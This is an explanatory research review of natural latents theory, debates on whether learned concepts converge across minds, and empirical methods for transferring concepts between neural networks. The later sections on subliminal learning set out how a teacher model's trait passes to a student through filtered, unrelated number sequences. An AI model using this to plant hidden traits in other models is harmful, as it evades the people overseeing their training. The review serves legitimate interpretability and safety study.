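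To see why Alice needs redundancy, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is a poor theory, but X₁ mediates, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. If A is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so A must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The proof doesn't use the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. A reader points out in the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* that this assumption excludes empty concepts. Without it, a latent that always has the same value would qualify, because it is a function of everything. A natural latent contains everything that each part reveals on its own, and every other mediator contains at least as much information. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each is a function of the other.

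The theorem also holds approximately when the two conditions are only approximately met. Suppose Bob's latent mediates to within ε_m bits of KL divergence, and each observation leaves at most ε_r bits of uncertainty about A. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) Then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_m + 2ε_r bits of uncertainty about A.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂, and takes the median of each batch, which is the side that came up more often.

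The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is almost fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly one bit, which gives a rough estimate of 0.06 bits on average.

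By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, which halves the bound. The true figure is lower still, about 0.04 bits, because knowing the bias is better than estimating it from another batch.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. An agent that explains the flips by their bias can recover the median, but one that stores only the median can't recover the bias, because the median isn't a natural latent. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 bit of that. Even if we know that both batches came up mostly heads, 900 heads in one suggests about 900 in the other.

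### Exact agreement on predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained networks never do. Agents that make similar predictions don't always have similar natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

Their counterexample is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty, because the input and output are almost independent in his model. Both latents satisfy the conditions to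 within about a billionth of a bit.

Fifty bits is small only compared with a million. Alice and Bob expect completely different outputs, and using the channel once would show which of them was right. The example therefore rules out a general bound based on KL divergence, but we can't infer much from it about two networks that give similar probabilities to nearly all the data they receive. Wentworth and Lorell accept that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. They also found a partial fix. Constructing each agent's latent with a particular resampling procedure gives the two latents similar implications for the data, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

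Nielsen and colleagues showed with their swapped dog and truck labels that the problem arises in the last layer of a classifier even when the KL divergence is close to zero.

### An agreed division into parts

Alice and Bob also have to divide the data into parts in the same way, and the choice of parts affects which concepts are natural. A single roll of a die reveals almost nothing about its bias, but 500 rolls reveal a good deal, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. Their error bound also grows with the number of parts, which is another reason to use a few large ones. The parts don't all have to reveal the concept. One of the authors confirms in the forum discussion that redundancy over any two parts is enough, as long as Bob's latent mediates between those two.

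Researchers have to choose how to divide a network's data into parts. One option is to split each document in a language model's training data in half. Either half is nearly always enough to tell whether the document is in French or English, so the language is close to redundant. But it is far from mediating, because two halves of a French document also share a topic, a style and often a cast of characters. The natural latent, if there is one, would have to include all of this and still be recoverable from each half. A researcher interested only in the language doesn't need a natural latent. The guarantee also holds for a redundant latent, as long as the second model's latents account for everything else the two halves share.

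### Noise and complete explanations

Very few pairs of observations have an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that a little noise can destroy one. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it, except that 1 per cent of the time X₂ is an independent toss. The two still share 0.955 bits of information. An exactly redundant latent can be computed from either variable alone, so f₁(X₁) must equal f₂(X₂) for every outcome that can occur. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so f₁(heads), f₁(tails), f₂(heads) and f₂(tails) must all be equal. The only exactly redundant latent is therefore a constant, which doesn't mediate because X₁ and X₂ are still dependent given it.

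A latent that explains everything also tends to contain more information than the parts share. If the second toss differs from the first 10 per cent of the time, they share 0.531 bits, but the simplest latent that fully mediates contains 0.873. A follow-up post, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), derives a general rule for this excess. Let R₁ be what X₂ adds to our knowledge of the latent once we know X₁, and let R₂ be the same with the observations exchanged. Then, for any latent Λ,

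R₁ + R₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

where I is mutual information, in bits. The last term is whatever the latent leaves unexplained. For the noisy copy, a complete explanation makes that term zero, so R₁ and R₂ must add up to at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits. One can reduce them only by choosing a latent that explains less.

The follow-up post also derives the full trade-off for normally distributed data. If Alice and Bob have almost identical views, the best latent that explains everything still leaves nearly half a bit that neither view reveals alone. The same is true of the biased coin, because a second batch of flips doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information regardless of batch size. Losing half a bit hardly changes the estimate of the coin's bias, since a batch of 1,000 flips provides more than 4 bits about it, but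 the same loss would be serious for a concept with only two possible values.

These results use a weaker form of redundancy than the theorem does. Each observation must give as much information about the latent as both do together, but it need not determine the latent. The room temperature meets this condition if the mirror and the skin nearly always agree. If every latent of this kind had a strictly redundant counterpart (such as "cold enough to fog the mirror"), the theorem would apply much more widely. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that every such latent has one, but they later found a fatal flaw in it, and the question remains open.

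*Introduction*, the opening post of the same series, reports that in the calculations with normal distributions, the best shared latent keeps the features on which two views agree closely and drops the weakly shared ones entirely. This predicts that as two observers' views become less alike, their common concepts will lose features one at a time instead of gradually becoming vaguer. The prediction could be tested on trained networks, but nobody knows yet whether it holds for them.

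### Being a function of the activations

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that some function, however complicated, recovers Alice's concept from Bob's latent. For example, if Bob's latent is X₁ itself, such as the raw pixels of half a photograph, then whether the photograph contains a dog may well be a function of those pixels, but finding that function requires solving image recognition.

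Even small networks can share a concept in the theorem's sense but represent it differently. For example, if two networks for modular addition use different frequencies, a number's position on one network's circle determines its position on the other's, but a linear probe that works on one can fail on the other.

In principle, one can apply the theorem to a language model by taking the two halves of a document as X₁ and X₂. The model's predictions about the second half depend on the first half only through its stored activations, so those activations together mediate between the halves, and any concept that both halves reveal must be a function of them. This conclusion is nearly trivial for a Transformer, because the stored activations include the word embeddings, from which one could recover the whole first half. A single layer at a single position need not mediate. The conclusion is more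 informative for a model like Mamba, which has to compress the first half into a state of fixed size.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that networks will use the concept, not just store it somewhere. A natural latent is the smallest quantity that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited capacity should tend to compute it while making a prediction. A system that has to cope with missing or unreliable inputs should also tend to track it, since it can be inferred from several inputs. This is plausible, but it depends on what learning favours, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the forum discussion, one of them warns that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused about it.

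### Are the abstractions in the world or in the learners?

Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a much broader claim than the theorem. It starts from the observation that usually only a small summary of any part of the world matters far away from it. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries and that a wide range of minds will converge on approximately the same ones. The theorem supports part of this by showing that certain summaries would carry over from one mind to another. It doesn't show that many such summaries exist, or that human concepts such as "chair" or "promise" are among them.

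Alfred Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept "blue". Harwood adds that to share concepts, agents also need similar surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computation. With that many conditions, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

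Harwood illustrates how goals shape concepts with a game on a board of 36 black and white squares, in which a player can flip one square at a time. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the middle black. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "middle", although they see the same board.

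The example is a weaker objection to natural latents than it looks. The squares start out random, so no part of the board gives information about any other, and the only natural latent is the empty one. Goals can evidently lead an agent to form concepts even in this case, but the game doesn't test whether they can stop an agent from learning natural latents that do exist in its environment.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis doesn't require similar senses, constraints or goals, and that a failure to converge when these differ would be strong evidence against it. Humans, for example, can't see radio waves but developed the concept once they became capable enough. The hypothesis does require agents to have broad abilities, because a narrow agent may need only a few of the natural concepts. Wentworth also expects those concepts to form a discrete set, so even narrow agents should draw from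 the same set. This makes the claim testable in principle, but unless someone specifies in advance how capable an agent has to be, a defender could dismiss any failure by saying the agent wasn't capable enough.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between the two. It compares learning to evolution, in which sharks and dolphins independently evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look different because they have no backbone. Similarly, learners may converge on a concept because they have similar data and pressures to compress it, but may not converge if their architectures or training differ.

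The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people on most photographs, but a change that people can barely see can make it confidently label an apple as a toaster. Fort and co-workers trained classifiers that had to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise. For example, turning a cloud into a mountain involved giving it a dark outline and turning its white areas into snow. The human-like concept of a mountain therefore depended on how the researchers built the classifier as well as on the photographs.

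The convergent hypothesis is easier to defend partly because it predicts less. One commenter suggests that the two hypotheses make much the same predictions, since the pressures to predict accurately and save resources may be nearly universal. The classifiers are evidence against this view, at least for current systems, because both kinds were under these pressures but only one learned concepts that held up under small changes to the image.

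Other sceptics argue from physics that even temperature depends on the observer's choices, such as how finely to divide the possible states of a gas, and that it corresponds to different microscopic properties in a gas of molecules and in radiation. Physicists also use different concepts at different scales, and the theories behind them don't always fit together smoothly. A system trained on data from every scale might therefore learn a patchwork of concepts instead of a single set.

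These points are stronger objections to the broad hypothesis than to the theorem. A natural latent only has to mediate between the chosen parts and be recoverable from each, so its microscopic basis can differ between systems. But the theorem still depends on the observer's choices, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data.

Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed can't settle this dispute. They share the same inputs, architecture and objective, so Harwood, Wentworth and the convergent hypothesis would all predict a good deal of agreement between them. It would be more informative to change the architecture, the kind of input or the objective one at a time and see which concepts the networks still share.

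### Relating a brain to a network

In *My hopes for alignment*, Garrett Baker proposes a different kind of guarantee, based on how two systems learn. Baker hopes singular learning theory (SLT) can relate what a network learns to what a human brain learns. The goal is a theorem that would limit how much two learners' values could differ, given each one's architecture, rewards and environment. Researchers could then use the theorem, with a very ethical person as one of the learners, to work out what training would give an AI system similar values.

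Baker argues that brains are almost certainly singular in the technical sense, because many different settings of their connections would produce the same behaviour. Singular learning theory (SLT) also makes few assumptions about the kind of model it describes. Progress in whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a particular brain in a computer, would supply the details about human brains.

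Baker acknowledges large gaps in the theory. It explains little about reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which is part of how brains learn. It is also unclear whether a system's values would survive if it reflected on them or came to understand the world in different terms. In *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*, a dialogue with kave, Baker adds that brains and Transformers may store values in different formats. In a toy example that Baker doesn't expect to be literally true, people might care mainly about how things feel, and a Transformer about how text looks as an input. The Transformer would then need much more data to learn human values and might learn to prefer cheerful text to happy people.

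Jeremy Gillen objects that a good theory of learning would still be a long way from a solution to alignment. Gillen worries that Baker's plan confuses levels of abstraction, like expecting the physics of transistors to explain Tetris. Baker replies that about seven levels separate transistors from Tetris, while only one separates a theory of how training shapes goals from a theory of values. By Baker's admittedly crude arithmetic, if crossing seven levels took 50 years, crossing one should take about seven years.

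Singular learning theory doesn't yet explain how training shapes goals, and its free energy formula gives the same result for two solutions with equal loss and complexity, even when their representations have nothing in common. A theorem about learned values would need to distinguish such solutions when they lead to different behaviour in new situations. It would also have to cover learners with different architectures and data, whereas existing results mostly compare solutions within a single network.

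## How well do learned concepts transfer between networks in practice?

Simple concepts often transfer well between networks, but usually only after researchers fit a map from one network's activations to the other's on suitable data. In the largest test on language models, a direction that makes one model refuse requests had about half its normal effect in other models when researchers fit the map only on ordinary questions, and its full effect when they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. But successful transfer is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it seems, because a flexible map can connect networks that rely on different information.

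### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, took two trained image networks, A and B, and froze both. They fed the activations from the front of A into the back of B through one new layer and trained only that layer on the original task. The new layer computes the same weighted sums of A's units at every position in the image. The score is

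stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of B

When the front of one network was joined to the back of another through a new layer, accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, wherever the networks were cut. This held for several designs, including a Transformer. Accuracy fell much more when the front came from an untrained network, especially at deeper cuts, which shows that the new layer couldn't solve the task alone.

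Networks trained with and without labels could also be stitched together. In one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. The two measures can differ because CKA includes parts of A's representation that B doesn't need, while stitching ignores them. Stitching can show that one representation is more useful than another. For example, a network trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000.

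### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be stitched together with a low penalty even when they rely on different information. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour. They stitched the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

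In a stricter test, the images were plain colours with no digits, the back came from a network trained only on grey digits, and accuracy was still 100 per cent. The front doesn't have to be a network. Smith and colleagues chose a random vector for each class, added noise to make thousands of artificial activations, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was between 97 and 100 per cent at the four later cuts they tried, but below 5 per cent at the two earliest. The original network's accuracy on real photographs was 76 per cent.

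Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works in these cases because the activations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any chosen targets, so a stitching layer trained on labels can map the "red" cluster to activations that the back of the digit network classifies as a zero. They also stitched a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that it classified a 7 as an 8. Bansal and colleagues' control with an untrained network doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network hardly clusters images by class.

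Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that in small image networks they could stitch a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspected that this odd result arose because the new connecting layer found activations that differed from the expected ones but led to similar answers.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, 2025) propose a way to fix the method. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front of A produces nearly the same activations as it does for the image. They then train the new layer on these synthetic inputs, using B's response to each as the target. If both networks rely on the same information, B should respond to a synthetic input much as it does to the original image. Otherwise,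 its responses will differ, and the layer trained on them will work badly on real images.

They report that this exposes differences that ordinary stitching misses in networks trained on different cues. It also makes networks trained to resist adversarial changes look less like ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies suggested. But the altered inputs are unlike anything B was trained on, so a poor result could reflect B's erratic behaviour on strange images as well as a difference in the information it uses.

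### Why the map needs a held-out test

A linear map between two layers of 4,096 units has about 16.8 million entries. It can fit any 4,096 linearly independent examples exactly, even if the two networks have nothing in common. With 5,400 examples, the best map between two unrelated sets of activations would still explain about 76 per cent (4,096/5,399) of the variance in the examples used to fit it. A penalty on large entries reduces this overfitting, but only a test on new examples shows whether the map reflects a real correspondence.

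The new examples also have to differ enough from the old ones. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between every pair of 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Maps fitted on questions from one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new questions from that domain, but −1.94 on questions from eight other domains. A single map fitted on all nine domains did nearly as well as the specialised maps, but a map fitted on eight had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth.

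### Anchors and unpaired examples

Some methods avoid fitting a large map on paired examples. In 2023, Moschella, Maiorca and co-workers introduced relative representations, which describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of k reference inputs, called anchors:

r(x) = (cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(a_k)))

Here f(x) is the original representation, a₁ to a_k are the anchors, and cos is cosine similarity. Suppose an input is at (3, 4) and the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8), and rotating or uniformly enlarging the whole space doesn't change it. If two networks' representations differ only by rotation and uniform scaling, a classifier trained on one network's relative representations will work on the other's without further training.

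Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, reports successful transfer between networks with different starting weights, designs and even kinds of data. For pictures and text, the anchors can be pictures and their captions, so the method still needs some matched examples. It is also sensitive to stretching. If the second network's vertical axis is three times as long, the same input has a relative representation of about (0.24, 0.97). Networks can differ in this way even when their predictions are identical.

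Jha and co-workers (2025) translated text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages, between models without any paired embeddings of the same text. Their method maps embeddings from each model into a common space and then into the other model's space. Training makes the translated embeddings hard to distinguish from real ones, returns an embedding to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and preserves the similarities between embeddings.

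Alignment without matched examples is possible because an irregular cloud of points fits onto a rotated copy of itself in only one way. It wouldn't work for an equilateral triangle, because turning the triangle by 120 degrees gives a perfect fit with every point matched to the wrong partner. Success is therefore good evidence that the two clouds have similar and distinctive shapes.

### Carrying directions between language models

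For language models, researchers mostly carry over single directions. Armstrong and colleagues obtained a refusal direction from a source model by subtracting its average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. They applied a fitted map to this direction, added the result to a target model's activations, and counted how often the target refused harmless requests. The score is

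recovery = (effect of the carried direction) / (effect of the target's own direction)

with both effects measured from the target's behaviour without steering. They also carried a direction that picks the correct answer to a question, tested on science questions (ARC) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and a probe for positive and negative reviews. For the reviews, the table gives accuracy instead of recovery. The target's own probe was right 89.5 per cent of the time.

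| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabelled text from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar text from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

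(A negative figure means that the direction chose answers worse than the target did unaided.)

The fitting text has to vary along the direction one wants to carry. For each main direction of variation, penalised regression keeps a share

s / (s + λ)

where s is the total squared variation of the fitting examples along that direction and λ is the penalty. If s is nine times λ, 90 per cent of the direction survives, and if s is a ninth of λ, only 10 per cent does. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score that needs no labels from the target. Refusal runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC itself, but without answers attached, so they hardly varied along a direction that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

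Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the mechanism for refusal corresponds across models. The 102 per cent result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The errors of an ordinary least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the source's units. So if some weighted sum perfectly separates harmful from harmless requests, the map reproduces the target's average activation for each group exactly, however the target represents them. (With a penalty, this is only approximately true.) In effect, the source's activations serve as labels for the requests, and the fit uses those labels to find the target's own direction. The 54 per cent result is more informative because that map was fitted on ordinary questions.

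Random directions are an essential control in transfer experiments. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed in which transferred directions changed behaviour, but random ones changed it about as much. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a similar problem in Agarwal's work on 20 ordered pairs of models, where transferred directions succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time, the target model's own directions 68.0 per cent, and the baseline 65.7 per cent.

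### Reading a concept and changing it

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) avoided the labelling problem by fitting their maps only on neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They transferred the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment between three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Probes and steering vectors need different calculations. A steering vector v is a change in model A's activations, so one applies the map from A to B, giving M_AB v. A probe w turns A's activations into a score. To use it on B, one translates B's activations h back into A's space first:

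w · (M_BA h) = (M_BAᵀ w) · h

The vector M_BAᵀ w is therefore the carried probe. The two maps are fitted separately and needn't be inverses of each other.

Probes carried from one model to another kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's performance above chance. Carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of their effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and concept. The gap is partly due to the scale, because the targets' own probes were nearly perfect and the score is insensitive to losses near its maximum. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better than steering vectors in nine of the 12 combinations. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than they fitted neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the map rather than from a difference between the models.

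### Does transfer fall with distance?

Armstrong and colleagues found no drop in the transfer of refusal between model families once the map's training data included text from the task. A refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had 101 per cent of the normal effect in a Llama model with 70 billion, and the reverse transfer had 96 per cent. But *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that, with its own method, refusal steering from a small Llama model worked far better in other Llama models than in Qwen models.

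How well concepts transfer seems to depend more on the kind of data a model learned from than on its size. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* fitted rotations that carry vectors from one model to another, using 6,000 words, and tested them on 300 words that shared no stems with those 6,000. Across 56 ordered pairs of language models, the transferred vectors' effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the target model's own vectors. The best linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78 to 0.85. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, transferred vectors had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the target's own. In the image classifiers, about two-thirds of the increase for the intended class also applied to closely related classes, so steering towards one animal would partly favour similar animals.

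### Carrying a whole dictionary

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried to transfer whole sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from small models to larger ones in the same family. They fitted linear maps in both directions between the models' activations. To use a small model's SAE on the larger model, they mapped the larger model's activations into the small model's space, applied the SAE, and mapped the result back. Because both maps are linear, they can be folded into the SAE's weights.

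SAEs carried over from the smaller model reconstructed the larger model's activations better than random SAEs, but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. A carried SAE can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Carried SAEs were still a good starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, whose two models learned from the same data, training that started from a carried SAE needed 30 to 50 per cent less computing to explain about 90 per cent of the variance.

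Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that track meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Steering a Gemma model to answer in another language also worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. One carried feature kept its original role of turning off an attention head in GPT-2 medium, but it also activated another head. A match in one role therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature has no new side effects. (Even between SAEs of a single network, Karl Li's ablations showed that many matched latents aren't interchangeable.)

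### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, a form of transfer that needs no fitted map. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything related to owls and trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student began to prefer owls too. This worked mainly when the teacher and student came from the same starting model.

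A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that both models start from weights θ, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs change by about JΔ, where J is the table of how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small gradient step of size η to reduce its squared error on these outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

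Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. They averaged the change that the instruction caused in the teacher's activations, and found that training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. Students also picked up random steering vectors, though these didn't give them any recognisable trait.

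Blank and colleagues investigated why the effect rarely transfers between models by testing whether steering a model towards a trait helped it predict numbers written by a model with that trait. Steering reliably helped when the numbers came from the same model, but steering an OLMo model made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model. They propose that a steering vector has some effects that models share, such as more talk of owls, and others that are specific to one model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. The filtered data contain only the specific effects, which don't help a student that associates different numbers with owls.

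The effect appears only under some training conditions. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only small additions to the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect first grows and then shrinks as these additions get larger, and disappears when all the weights are trained. Blank and colleagues also saw traits transfer only with LoRA.

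These results suggest that two models can share a concept's main effect but not its side effects, which depend on the particular weights. They are weaker evidence about the effect of random initial weights. The teacher and student started from the same trained model, so they were almost identical before the experiment began, while Qwen and OLMo differ in their data and design as well as their starting weights. Shared initial weights may matter much less over a full training run, since Mutlu's digit classifiers started with the same weights but ended up with different representations.

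### What has to be redone for a new model

Labels are the easiest part to reuse between networks. With 200 unlabelled questions from the task, an ARC direction transferred from another network recovered 88 per cent of the normal effect, while directions built in the target network without labels failed. Labelling the same 200 questions for the target raised this to 109 per cent, so new labels still help. Transferring a refusal direction saves little, because the 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that improve the map between networks are enough to find the target's own direction, which recovered 97 per cent.

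Researchers have to fit a new map for each pair of models, even if the two differ only in their random seed, and the fitting text must cover the situations in which the concept will be used. With access to both models' activations, this takes little compute, since it only requires running them on a few thousand texts. The layer and the steering strength may also need to change. In the largest Qwen model that Armstrong and colleagues tested, even the model's own refusal direction worked only at three-quarters of its depth, while halfway was enough for most of the others. Each transferred probe or steering vector then needs a test on a small set of labelled examples in the new model, with random directions for comparison.

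Researchers still have to repeat most of a detailed analysis when moving to a new network. SAEs transferred from another network need further training, and attention heads with the same role can be in different layers even when the networks differ only in their random seed. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test SAE features or circuits, and they expect these may need other kinds of map. The theorem on natural latents doesn't remove this work, because the translation it guarantees may be very hard to find.
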